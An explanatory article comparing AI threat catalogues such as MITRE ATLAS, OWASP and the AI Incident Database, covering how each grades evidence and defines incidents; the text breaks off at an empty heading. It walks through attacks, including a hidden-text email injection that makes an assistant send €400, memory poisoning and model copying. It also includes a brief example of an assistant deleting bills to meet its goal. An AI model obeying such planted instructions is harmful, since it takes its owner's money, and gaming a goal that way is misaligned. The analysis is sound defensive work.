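# How AI threat taxonomies grade evidence and where their coverage falls short

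## What are the main catalogues of AI threats, and what does each one record?

A catalogue of AI threats is a public reference work that lists what can go wrong with artificial intelligence systems, or what already has. Security teams use them to decide what to test and guard against, and policymakers use them as evidence when they write rules. The best known are MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the MIT AI Risk Repository. ATLAS collects methods for attacking AI systems. The OWASP list ranks security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), and has a companion list for AI agents. The AIID and the OECD monitor both log real-world events. The MIT repository gathers the risks that other documents name.

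These catalogues count different things, and much of the confusion about how dangerous AI has proved so far comes from mixing those things up.

### The vocabulary

An AI assistant that reads a household's email and pays its bills has a *vulnerability*, a flaw that someone could use against it, if it cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from text in an incoming message. An *exploit* is a working way to use that flaw, such as an email with white text on a white background that orders the assistant to send €400 to a stranger's account. In a demonstration, a security researcher proves that the exploit works by sending that email to her own test account, so no one else is harmed.

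The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an *incident* as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Four kinds of harm qualify: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. If a real household's assistant pays the €400, that is an incident, because the lost money is harm to property. If the owner notices the pending payment and cancels it in time, the OECD calls the event a *hazard*, because it could plausibly have led to an incident. AIID classifies such cases differently, with separate categories for near harm and alleged harm.

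The *risk* is the possibility that households will lose money in this way, judged by how likely and how large the loss is. It exists before any email arrives, and a person can write it down without having seen a case. A *mitigation* is a measure against the threat, such as a rule that the bank releases no payment above €50 until the owner confirms it.

*Misaligned behaviour* occurs when the assistant pursues something its owner did not intend, without an attacker causing it as the sender does in the white-letter email. For example, the owner tells the assistant to make sure that no unpaid bill is left in the inbox, and the assistant deletes the bills.

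Engineers tend to treat deliberate attacks and unintended failures separately. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), which presents a method for scoring AI projects against ATLAS, assigns deliberate attacks to security and unintended failures to safety, and holds that the two need different kinds of assessment. The deleted bills are a safety problem, whereas ATLAS and the OWASP lists come from security.

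### Attacks and weaknesses

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, maintains ATLAS (the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). Its forerunner, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, appeared in October 2020. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced it as a joint release with MITRE to which 11 organisations, including IBM and NVIDIA, had contributed. The ATLAS website followed in June 2021.

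MITRE ATLAS takes its layout from ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The columns of the matrix are tactics, the goals an attacker has at each stage, such as getting a foothold or stealing data. Each column lists techniques, which are methods of reaching that goal, and some techniques are divided into sub-techniques. Case studies show how particular attackers or testers used techniques in sequence. Of the 16 tactics, 14 come from ATT&CK, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts. The two found only in ATLAS cover gaining access to a model, whether through public queries or by obtaining its internal parameters, and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a copy to practise on.

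The matrix has grown quickly. It had 30 techniques and 13 case studies when the site launched (MITRE, 2021), and 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 release (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). By the May 2026 release, it had 101 techniques, according to MITRE's data file (2026), and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders. The growth reflects both new attacks and more people working on the matrix. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say a partnership with 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several large banks, helped develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also moved to monthly releases.

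Security analysts and the people who build or install AI systems use ATLAS to assess threats and to plan red-team exercises, in which an organisation's own testers play the attacker. MITRE (2023) says ATLAS draws on observed attacks and on "realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups. Secondary accounts often leave out the demonstrations. CyberDefenders, for example, calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems", but its first example is a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team attacked a Microsoft model that allocated cloud resources. The testers sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it mishandled, and used those inputs to make the original approve requests it should have refused. Another case study, which MITRE cites in its fact sheet, describes an attack on a facial recognition system at a foreign tax authority,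 with losses above $77 million. The total of 57 case studies therefore includes exercises as well as crimes.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for short ranked lists of the worst weaknesses in software. Its list for LLM applications dates from 2023, and the third edition came out on 4 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the list is intended for developers, data scientists and security professionals. OWASP (2026) reported more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition within 48 hours.

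The OWASP list always has ten entries. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order. Prompt injection, the weakness behind the white-letter email, comes first; it occurs when a model treats planted text as an instruction. Sensitive information disclosure is second, and excessive agency, which means that a system has more tools or permissions than its job requires, is third. Supply chain risks and the poisoning of data or models are fourth and fifth. The lower half consists of unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources), misinformation, the exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (faults in the stores of documents that a model searches) and, last, careless handling of a model's output. The entries are best described as classes of weakness, though they mix things an attacker does, such as prompt injection,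 with problems such as misinformation, which a model can produce without an attacker.

The companion OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications dates from late 2025 and has the same format. It covers agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email, databases or payment services instead of only producing text. The 2026 LLM list includes mappings to both the agentic list and ATLAS, which helps readers find related entries across the three.

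### Events

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small organisation chartered for the purpose, runs it with substantial support from the Digital Safety Research Institute. The database's founders modelled it on the accident records that aviation and road authorities keep so that engineers can avoid repeating accidents. Its examples of incidents include an autonomous car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash, and a facial recognition system that leads to the arrest of an innocent person. Its stated users include system architects, product developers, policy researchers, public relations managers and the general public.

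Anyone may submit an event to AIID, and editors decide what to do with it. The top three entries on the site's leaderboard account for 1,151 new incidents: 902 from the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, 156 from anonymous submitters and 93 from a former data editor. Nearly four-fifths of those came from Atherton, so the database's growth depends a good deal on one person's work. The same three entries account for 4,687 *reports*, which AIID counts separately from incidents. A report is one article or document about an incident, and a notorious incident has many.

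The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched its monitor in 2023 to inform policy discussions. An expert group on AI incidents initiated it, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Software handles most of the tasks that AIID leaves to people. A commercial news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same occurrence into "events". Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.

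It is unclear how many entries this yields. The OECD's methodology gives an average of around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and 30 a day in another, which works out to about 3,650 or about 11,000 entries a year. The OECD also changed its sorting method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries to match, so comparisons of the monitor's data over time need care.

### Published risks

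The MIT AI Risk Repository, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in 2024, records risks whether or not they have occurred. It contains more than 1,700 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks and classifications, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* Each entry cites the document that named the risk, with a quotation and a page number. The repository has the widest intended audience of all the catalogues: researchers, developers, businesses, evaluators, auditors, policymakers and regulators.

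The team sorts the entries in two ways. The causal scheme classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is caused intentionally, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The second scheme sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains, ranging from discrimination to environmental harm. The deleted bills would go in the subdomain for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with those of their designers or users. The OWASP list for LLM applications has no heading for such misaligned behaviour among its ten.

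### Why the totals do not add up

Poisoned training data is an example of how differently the catalogues divide threats. ATLAS lists "Poison Training Data" and "Publish Poisoned Datasets" as separate techniques. OWASP has a single class for data and model poisoning. MIT's subject scheme puts every kind of attack on AI systems into one subdomain, along with the vulnerabilities that make the attacks possible. Adding the three catalogues together would count the same danger several times, and the number of times would depend only on how finely each organisation divided it.

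If the white-letter email were used to steal from a thousand households in a week, none of the catalogues' totals would show a thousand thefts. ATLAS might add one case study but no technique, since its matrix already includes prompt injection. OWASP's list would still have ten entries. AIID's editors might open one incident and attach dozens of reports to it. The OECD's software might log one event, or two if newspapers were still covering the thefts after four days, when the system stops attaching new articles to an existing entry. MIT's repository would change only after somebody published a framework that named the risk and the team added it.

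Comparing the catalogues by ratio is as misleading as adding up their entries. MIT's list of 1,700 risks and ATLAS's list of 101 techniques do not mean that 17 dangers exist for every known method of attack. The ATLAS count also depends on whether sub-techniques are included. In August 2026, *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, an explainer from the security company Expel, listed 77 sub-techniques in addition to the 101 techniques, for a total of 178 entries.

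Anyone who wants to combine records from different sources has to sort them into common categories, as OWASP's project did for its 2026 edition. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project pooled 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and found 6,639 with enough detail to classify. Among those, a software flaw that may never have been exploited could count as much as an injury to a person.

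| Catalogue | Purpose | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Help security teams anticipate and rehearse attacks on AI systems | Attack technique |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Direct developers to the most serious weaknesses in LLM software | Class of weakness |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Do the same for AI agents | Class of weakness |
| AI Incident Database | Preserve a record of failures so that designers can avoid repeating them | Event |
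| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Supply current evidence for policy | Event |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Provide a common frame of reference for AI risks | Risk named in another document |

### Three questions to ask of each catalogue

Since size is no guide, a comparison has to rest on the rules by which each catalogue works.

The catalogues require different kinds of evidence for an entry. ATLAS accepts a laboratory result, and since September 2025 it has labelled its techniques by maturity, meaning the level of evidence behind their use. AIID and the OECD require an event, though they define its boundaries differently. MIT requires only that a published framework name the risk. An entry can therefore represent anything from a documented theft to an informed concern.

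Only OWASP publishes a ranking of threats, and its 2026 ranking was the first to combine a practitioner vote with incident records. ATLAS can be filtered by maturity, which Cunningham and Dotter present as a way to help set priorities, but strong evidence that an attack works does not show that it does much damage. The OECD's software labels each event by severity. MIT's two schemes sort risks but do not rank them.

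ATLAS links its techniques to mitigations, and OWASP's guidance pairs weaknesses with advice on how to reduce them. Records of events mostly describe what went wrong, leaving the reader to work out what would have prevented it. Where a catalogue does name a defence, it matters which attack the defence is meant to stop. MITRE describes mitigations as concepts and technologies that keep an attack from succeeding. By that standard, the bank's confirmation rule is a good mitigation for the €400 payment, which it stops, but it would not prevent the bills from being deleted.

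## How does MITRE ATLAS tell laboratory results from real attacks?

ATLAS puts laboratory findings, red-team exercises and crimes in the same matrix. MITRE distinguishes them with maturity grades, which it introduced with version 5.0.0 of the data. At first the grades appeared only in the data file that software developers download, but by May 2026 the website had a filter for them.

A top grade is good evidence that somebody has carried out the attack, but a lower grade is much weaker evidence that nobody has. The grades don't measure how dangerous a technique is.

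### The three grades

A technique is *feasible* if someone has shown it works "in a research or academic setting". It is *demonstrated* if a red team or another tester has made it work against "a realistic AI-enabled system". It is *realized* if a threat actor (a person or group that deliberately attacks a system) has used it in a real-world incident that targeted an AI-enabled system.

Suppose the household's email assistant has a memory of notes about its owner's preferences, which it consults in every new session. An attacker wants to plant a note that invoices from a certain firm never need the owner's approval. If a doctoral student gets a small model on her own computer to save such a note, she has shown that the technique is feasible. If a red team plants the note in a commercial assistant, using a test account and an ordinary email, the technique is demonstrated. If a fraudster does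 the same to a stranger's assistant, the technique is realized.

The top grade requires both a threat actor and an AI-enabled target. The first condition rules out cases where an assistant goes wrong without an attacker, and the second seems to exclude crimes in which the attacker uses AI to deceive a person.

Case studies have a separate label, either *exercise* or *incident*. Microsoft's red-team attack on its own cloud model is an exercise, and the fraud against the tax authority's facial recognition system is an incident. The label applies to the whole episode, but each method used in it has its own maturity grade. An episode usually involves several methods, from opening an account to taking the money, so one crime can support the top grade for all of them.

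### How the grades fall

Version 2026.07 of the data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), includes entries dated as late as 31 July 2026. The table shows the grades of the 143 techniques and sub-techniques numbered up to AML.T0090, about four-fifths of the catalogue. The remaining entries are generally newer, and their grades may be distributed differently.

| Grade | Techniques and sub-techniques | Share |
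|---|---|---|
| Realized | 57 | 40% |
| Demonstrated | 71 | 50% |
| Feasible | 15 | 10% |

By MITRE's grading, 86 of these 143 techniques have not yet appeared in a real attack on an AI system. The number of realized techniques, 57, equals the number of case studies in the May release only by coincidence, since some of those case studies are exercises.

The grades vary with the kind of technique. MITRE gives 38 of the 143 techniques only the platform label "Enterprise", and many of these are ordinary steps in a computer break-in, such as opening accounts or finding passwords. Twenty of the 38 are graded as realized. Another 15 apply only to AI agents, and just three of those are graded as realized: slipping a malicious tool into the supply of add-ons for agents, having a victim's agent use such a tool, and sending data out through an agent's tools. The three could be stages of one attack.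 For the first, MITRE cites a report about a malicious email tool that stole its users' messages, and that case might account for all three grades.

### Memory poisoning, step by step

MITRE added memory poisoning to ATLAS in the same release as the maturity field. It was one of 14 agent techniques that MITRE developed with Zenity, an AI agent security company. MITRE explains that assistants save memories during normal conversation, for example when a user asks one to remember a preference. An attacker who can get an assistant to read their text can therefore get it to save a false memory, which will influence later sessions.

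Evidence from outside the laboratory came in February 2026. According to Automation Switch's *how ai agent memory gets poisoned*, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts in 60 days, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, meant to influence assistants' memories for promotional purposes. Some were in links that opened an assistant with the prompt already filled in, some were hidden in content the assistant would read, and some relied on users to paste them in. Microsoft matched the activity to ATLAS's entry for memory poisoning.

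The July data file still lists memory poisoning as demonstrated. MITRE last modified the entry on 27 May, more than three months after Microsoft's announcement, but most entries have that date, so the change was probably a bulk edit.

One possible reason is that Microsoft counted attempts. Fifty prompts on the web do not show that any assistant saved a false memory, or that anybody bought the wrong product because of one, so a cautious editor could reasonably wait for a case with a victim. A less convincing explanation is that MITRE does not regard companies promoting themselves as threat actors, since its own description of the technique includes planting memories that serve an adversary's hidden agenda, such as manipulating the user.

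The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques. By July 2026 only one of them, sending data out through an agent's tools, had the top grade, and the other 14 were graded "demonstrated". Red teams had evidently learned to attack agents in many ways that MITRE had not yet linked to a crime.

### Why some grades look too low

Caution does not explain every low grade. In April 2026 MITRE added a sub-technique for phishing with deepfakes (synthetic recordings or images that imitate a real person). In the July file, its grade is "feasible", the lowest level. Yet its description refers to extensive criminal campaigns and cites ten entries from the AI Incident Database (AIID), one from the OECD's monitor and a warning from the FBI. One of the AIID entries is a reported fraud in which a fake video of a chief financial officer cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

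The condition about targets may be the reason. In the Arup case, criminals used AI against people, so it may not count as an attack on an AI-enabled system. But MITRE grades ordinary phishing as realized, and phishing also targets people.

The entries for reconnaissance are harder to explain in that way. An attacker can learn how a company uses AI by reading what its staff publish. ATLAS has separate sub-techniques for this, and it rates reading preprints as demonstrated but reading journals and reading technical blogs as only feasible. A feasible rating means that a technique has worked only in an academic setting, which is hard to believe of reading a company's blog.

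Another check is to compare ATLAS with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks. Of the 143 ATLAS entries, 27 have a counterpart in ATT&CK, and ATLAS grades ten of those below realized. One of the ten is OS credential dumping, which means taking passwords and similar secrets from a computer's operating system. ATT&CK covers it because criminals do it in ordinary break-ins, but ATLAS grades it as demonstrated.

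MITRE may derive these grades from ATLAS's own case studies, which would explain all of them. A technique would be graded realized if it appears in an incident, demonstrated if it appears only in exercises, and feasible if it has no case study. This is a guess from the pattern, since MITRE's published definitions contain no such rule. If it is right, a low grade may mean only that nobody has written up a real attack as an ATLAS case study, even if the evidence is already in AIID.

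Matching an attack to a technique also takes judgement. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), which presents a tool for linking activity on a computer to ATT&CK techniques, notes that closely related techniques often rely on the same basic operations. An action seen in isolation could therefore fit more than one technique. ATLAS has the same problem. If a web page tells an assistant to remember a brand, an analyst could record that as prompt injection, memory poisoning or both, and the choice could decide which technique's grade rises.

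### What the top grade leaves out

The top grade requires only one real incident involving one threat actor. That is a sensible standard for showing that a technique works outside the laboratory, where criminals often lack the advantages researchers give themselves. In what ATLAS calls white-box optimization, for instance, the attacker has full access to the target model while designing an input to fool it. MITRE notes that attackers who can only send queries are generally less successful and need more attempts.

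The grade does not show how often an attack happens. A theft that happened once and a fraud that happens every day receive the same grade. A technique's record in the data file contains a description, dates, references, the grade and a few broad platform labels such as "Generative AI", but it has no field for frequency, success rate, severity or the models affected.

The grade also cannot go down when an attack stops working. ATLAS grades *jailbreaking*, or getting a language model to ignore its safety rules, as realized. According to its description, attackers often write jailbreaks for particular models, and developers keep updating their defences. A prompt that worked on one company's chatbot two years ago may fail on every current model, but the technique will stay realized because a threat actor once used it.

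Grades can also mislead when a technique has sub-techniques. ATLAS grades extracting private information by querying a model as realized, but only one of the technique's three sub-techniques, copying the model itself, has that grade. The other two, working out whether a person's data was in the training set and reconstructing training data, are graded feasible. A hospital worried about patients' records could easily take the main entry's grade as evidence of attacks on training data, when the grade may be based on model theft.

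Prompt injection has the same problem. ATLAS rates the main technique as realized, along with its direct form, in which the attacker types instructions to the model. It rates the indirect form, in which the model reads instructions planted in other material, as only demonstrated. The white-letter email to the household's assistant is an example of the indirect form.

### ATT&CK's stricter rule

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", whereas ATLAS also includes realistic demonstrations. ATT&CK's most detailed entries, called procedures, are specific ways attackers have been seen carrying out a technique. Readers of ATT&CK therefore need a maturity grade less, because its entries are based on real use.

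ATT&CK also records who the attackers are. Version 20, which MITRE released in October 2026, covers 182 groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns. ATT&CK links techniques to the groups and software that use them, so an analyst can count how many known attackers use each one. ATLAS has no record of attackers on that scale, and its smaller set of case studies includes exercises.

Under the stricter rule, ATLAS would admit only techniques that attackers had already used against AI systems, so it would have to drop the 86 entries rated below "realized", including 14 of the 15 techniques from September 2025, most of which concern agents. Companies would then learn about many weaknesses in their new agents only after someone had exploited them. The catalogue would also still miss real attacks that nobody noticed or reported. For a technology as new as AI agents, it seems better to admit demonstrations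 and label them clearly, as long as nobody reads the label as a measure of how common an attack is.

ATT&CK has also begun to cover AI. Version 20 includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and new techniques that target or use AI, so someone looking for real attacks that involve AI has to consult both ATLAS and ATT&CK.

### Setting priorities

Cunningham and Dotter recommend using the filter to "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats", which treats mature evidence as if it showed a mature threat. But a mature threat can have a low evidence grade. For example, criminals have used deepfake phishing for years, and it still has the lowest grade.

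A security team with a week to test a new system could reasonably use the filter to start with realized techniques, because attackers have carried out each of them at least once. But if the makers of the household's assistant looked only at realized techniques, they would see prompt injection as a general heading and would not see indirect injection or memory poisoning, two of the attacks that an assistant with access to email and a bank account most needs to withstand.

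Better ways of setting priorities use information that the grade lacks. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) sorts 333 ATT&CK techniques into three tiers, largely by how many known entities use each one. The most urgent tier includes techniques with ten or more users, techniques with at least six users for which ATT&CK lists no more than two data sources for detection, and techniques linked to software flaws that ransomware attackers have exploited. The remaining techniques with at least three users go into the middle tier, and the rest go into the lowest.

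That method measures how widely attackers have adopted a technique. This is closer to what a hospital needs to know, but it still does not give the number of attacks. The method would be hard to extend to ATLAS because MITRE publishes explicit links to it for only 33 of the 333 techniques, and the study had to infer the rest.

Huang and colleagues start from the organisation's own defences and give each ATLAS technique *t* a pair of values, (*F<sub>t</sub>*(**s**), *I<sub>t</sub>*). *F<sub>t</sub>*(**s**) is how feasible the attack is given **s**, the state of the defences, and *I<sub>t</sub>* is its impact, which they calculate independently. The weakest defence limits the score when all of them are mandatory, but the strongest available one counts when one defence can compensate for another.

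Huang and colleagues use "feasible" to mean that a technique would work against a particular project, whereas MITRE uses it to mean that someone has made the technique work somewhere. If the household's bank holds every payment above €50 until the owner confirms it, the theft of €400 becomes much less feasible for that household, whatever grade ATLAS gives to prompt injection. The method Huang and colleagues use depends on someone judging the defences and the impact correctly, but it at least separates the strength of the evidence from the size of the danger.

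### The OpenClaw investigation

Grades are also more useful if they are current. MITRE posted ATLAS updates in only three months of 2024, with a gap from March to October. It now releases updates monthly and also has the Rapid Response Report, a format for analysing new AI security incidents quickly.

An early example of faster work was MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. Sundar (2026) announced the results on 9 February in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. MITRE's analysts studied incidents in which the agent's design gave attackers new ways to get commands carried out. They matched the steps of each attack to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed the order of the steps, and looked for *chokepoints*, the techniques on which attackers rely.

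Two sub-techniques in the data file fit an agent of this kind. Both date from 30 January, ten days before the announcement. In one, the victim's agent uses a tool that an attacker has tampered with. In the other, the victim clicks a malicious link, and a badly configured agent lets the website connect to it. By July the file listed the first as realized and the second as demonstrated. The connection to OpenClaw is likely but not certain, because neither entry mentions it.

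Speed makes the distinction between exercises and incidents more important. Sundar refers to "OpenClaw incidents", but security researchers also use "incident" for flaws they find and test themselves. Only an attack by a threat actor on someone else's agent would justify the top grade.

The search for chokepoints may help defenders more than the grades do. If most ways of taking over an agent depend on the same step, blocking that step is worthwhile even when nobody knows how often attackers try it. But a chokepoint for OpenClaw may not be one for other agents. For example, an email assistant that cannot install new tools would gain little from a defence against poisoned tools.

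## What do AI incident databases count as an incident?

ATLAS is organized around attackers' methods, whereas the AI Incident Database (AIID) collects cases of harm. An event can qualify for AIID if an AI system contributed to harming someone, whether or not anyone attacked the system. The Arup fraud qualifies even though the criminals targeted a person rather than an AI system. A new attack that has worked only in a laboratory does not qualify, because it has harmed no one.

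The OECD's monitor also starts from harm, but it uses the word "incident" differently. If a self-driving car runs a stop sign and another driver swerves just in time, the event is an incident under AIID's rules and a hazard under the OECD's. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), no consensus definition of an incident had emerged by July 2025.

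### Recording allegations

The AI Incident Database (AIID) records public allegations of harm or near harm, and its editors do not decide whether each one is true, as Atherton and McGregor explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). If job applicants sue a company over hiring software that they say discriminates against women, the editors can open an entry before a court rules. AIID's current rules date from 1 October 2026, when it published the second version of the guide.

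Editors word each entry to show how firm the claim is. They write "reportedly" or "allegedly" while the facts are in dispute, and state a violation directly once a court or regulator has found one. When a company settles without admitting wrongdoing, they keep the word "alleged". If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify or remove the entry.

Every incident needs a *baseline report*, the source an editor uses to establish what happened. Editors look first for an official public document, such as a court filing, a recall notice or a company's disclosure. Their next choice is independent news reports with clear sourcing, followed by specialised or local outlets with unique facts. They accept a first-hand social media post when it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. Among sources of equal quality, editors choose the earliest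 one without a paywall.

Official documents come first because they are close to the event, but they are not necessarily neutral. Atherton and McGregor warn that an institution can be authoritative about what it did while protecting itself when it describes who was responsible. They think the strongest records combine official documents with journalism.

### The five questions

The AI Incident Database encourages people to submit events even when they are in doubt, so most of the sorting falls to the editors. They ask five questions:

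1. Is there a specific event, or a series of events that someone can trace?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

For the third question, editors use a *but-for test*. An event is not an AI incident if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system does not have to be the only or main cause, and passing the test does not mean that the developer broke the law or built the system badly.

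The theft of €400 from the household passes the test, because the white-letter email would have done nothing if no assistant had read it and acted on it. If a thief had guessed the owner's password and used the bank's website, the theft would not pass, even if the home had many AI products. Atherton and McGregor give a similar example of a company whose AI programme exposes employees' data through badly set access controls. AI played no part in that exposure, even though it was the purpose of the programme.

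The threshold for harm is fairly low. A court filing that a lawyer later corrects, an unjustified account suspension, or brief damage to someone's reputation may be enough. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline are not enough unless the outage has a serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care.

### Incidents, issues and variants

AIID originally had only one category, the incident. By late 2022 it held more than 300 incidents, and its review queue had filled with reports of dangers that had not yet led to a known harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second category for these reports, the *issue*, which covers alleged harms that an AI system has not yet caused or that nobody has yet detected.

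Their main example concerned facial recognition at checkpoints where Israeli security forces screen Palestinians. AIID had received at least nine reports about it, but none identified a person whom the system had mistaken for someone else. An editor could argue that the system's existence already violated people's privacy. Another could reply that the soldiers would impose much the same harms without it, in which case the but-for test fails. The reports could at least enter the database as issues while the editors waited for a clearer case.

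McGregor and colleagues borrowed the idea from computer security, where the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, a public register of software flaws, distinguishes a flaw from an event in which that flaw exposes data. They argued that people should not need to see a breach before fixing a flaw.

AIID records much less about an issue than about an incident. It stores each source as a report, with the source's title, author, publication date and text. For an incident, the editors add a record with a neutral title, a short description, the date of the event, and tags for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. An issue has only the report. A carmaker's engineer can search the text of the issues, but can't use tags to find every reported weakness in one type of system. If five newspapers cover the same flaw, no shared record links their articles.

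The 2022 proposal also introduced *variants*, which are separate events that involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms. If the checkpoint system misidentified a second person in the same way as the first, the second case would be a variant, and editors could log it without repeating all their work. McGregor and colleagues proposed numbering variants after the original incident, so the third variant of incident 50 would be AIID:50.3.

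Under the 2026 rules, an event normally has to meet all three conditions to count as a variant. When the system is unknown or the mechanism differs, it is usually safer for editors to open a new incident and link the two. They can also open a new incident when recording the event as a variant would hide something important, such as a different institution's response. A lawsuit or recall that follows an event belongs to the original record and doesn't count as a variant or a new incident.

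### What the editors leave out

Atherton and McGregor say that editors should normally exclude material such as forecasts, general criticism of a product, routine outages, and statistics that nobody can trace to particular events from the incident collection. A source of this kind can still qualify if it documents an event that passes the tests.

Two of the exclusions matter most for anyone using AIID to judge how dangerous AI is. The first covers benchmark failures and other model errors that stay inside testing or private drafting. Suppose a language model invents a court case while helping a lawyer write a motion. If the lawyer notices and deletes the citation, the mistake is a product error or at most an issue. It becomes an incident if she files the motion with the citation still in it, because the court and the other parties then have to deal with it. Since the same model mistake counts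 as an incident only when it affects people in this way, AIID can be used to study the effects of such errors but not how often models make them.

The second exclusion covers proof-of-concept attacks that cause no harm and put no outsider at credible risk of it. Microsoft's red-team attack on its own cloud model, which has a case study in ATLAS, would be at most an issue in AIID. The 50 promotional prompts that Microsoft later found on the web are harder to classify because companies had aimed them at real users. Atherton and McGregor allow a failed attack to count as near harm if a real target came close to harm and something outside the system prevented it. An editor would probably still choose "issue" without a record of what any of those prompts did to an assistant or its owner.

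### Near harm and the two robots

AIID counts near harm as an incident but defines the term narrowly. The AI system must have helped start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something independent of the system must have stopped it. Atherton and McGregor illustrate this with two robots. One behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which is near harm. The other detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, which usually isn't near harm because a built-in safeguard worked as intended.

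The distinction is useful because software blocks bad inputs and stops faulty processes all the time, and a database that logged each occasion would soon contain little else. A safeguard that works is also some evidence that the system as a whole is safe, which isn't true when a passing worker happens to prevent the harm.

But whether an event counts as an incident can depend on who built the safeguard. Suppose the assistant follows a thief's instruction to make the €400 payment, but the household's bank holds the money until the owner confirms, and she refuses. Because the bank is independent of the assistant, the event is near harm and AIID can record it as an incident. If the assistant's developer had built the same confirmation step into the product, the event would usually not count, even though the assistant would still have obeyed the thief and only the confirmation step would have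 prevented the loss.

It can also be hard to tell where a system ends. Atherton and McGregor define AI systems broadly enough to include human operators and the procedures around them. A safety driver who grabs the wheel of a self-driving test car resembles the worker who cuts the power, but her employer put her there as a safeguard. The definition of near harm does not settle whether to treat her as part of the system, and a company's road tests could produce dozens of incidents or none depending on the answer.

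### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD avoids this problem by classing both robots as hazards. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) counts near misses as hazards, no matter who or what prevented the harm.

Perset and Aranda also add levels above the ordinary incident and hazard. A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious violation of rights. A disaster disrupts a whole community or society severely enough that it may be unable to cope. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. They leave each country to decide what "serious" means.

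The OECD's idea of an incident is broader than AIID's in one respect. Perset and Aranda include harm that occurs while a company is developing a system, such as copyright infringement through training on proprietary material. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to treat an event as an AI incident merely because someone collected data to train AI. The unlicensed use of a photographer's archive to train an image generator could therefore count as an incident for the OECD but not for AIID.

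People apply the definitions at AIID, while the OECD uses language models. The models label each news event twice, first from a summary and then from the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among the articles. If two of an event's three articles are labeled hazards, the event becomes a hazard, even if the first pass labeled it an incident. The label therefore depends partly on how journalists wrote about the event, and the OECD does not independently verify their reports.

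Automation produces far more entries. AIID added 148 incidents from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), and its incident numbering had reached 1,618. In early December, the OECD's automated *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards.

Many of the hazards are only warnings. Of 17 entries at the top of the monitor's list, all dated 1 or 2 December 2026, eight were incidents and nine were hazards. Seven of the nine hazards were warnings about AI from officials, regulators or public figures, including Elon Musk on human extinction and Denmark's central bank on cyberattacks. Another was about Chinese companies using desktop chips to get around export controls. In the only near miss, security teams stopped an AI-assisted attack on two Greek ministries.

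The definition permits this because Perset and Aranda count AI-related risks as hazards if they could lead to incidents. A speech about extinction would fail the first of AIID's five questions. The defenders in the Greek attack were independent of the attackers' AI, so the attack could count as an incident at AIID if a source described what it nearly achieved.

The OECD plans to let people submit events directly. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a form with 29 items, seven of them compulsory. One compulsory item is severity, on a scale from "hazard" to "disaster". Submissions could bring in events that never reach the news, but people with a stake in the result would also do more of the initial classification.

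### A stop sign under both schemes

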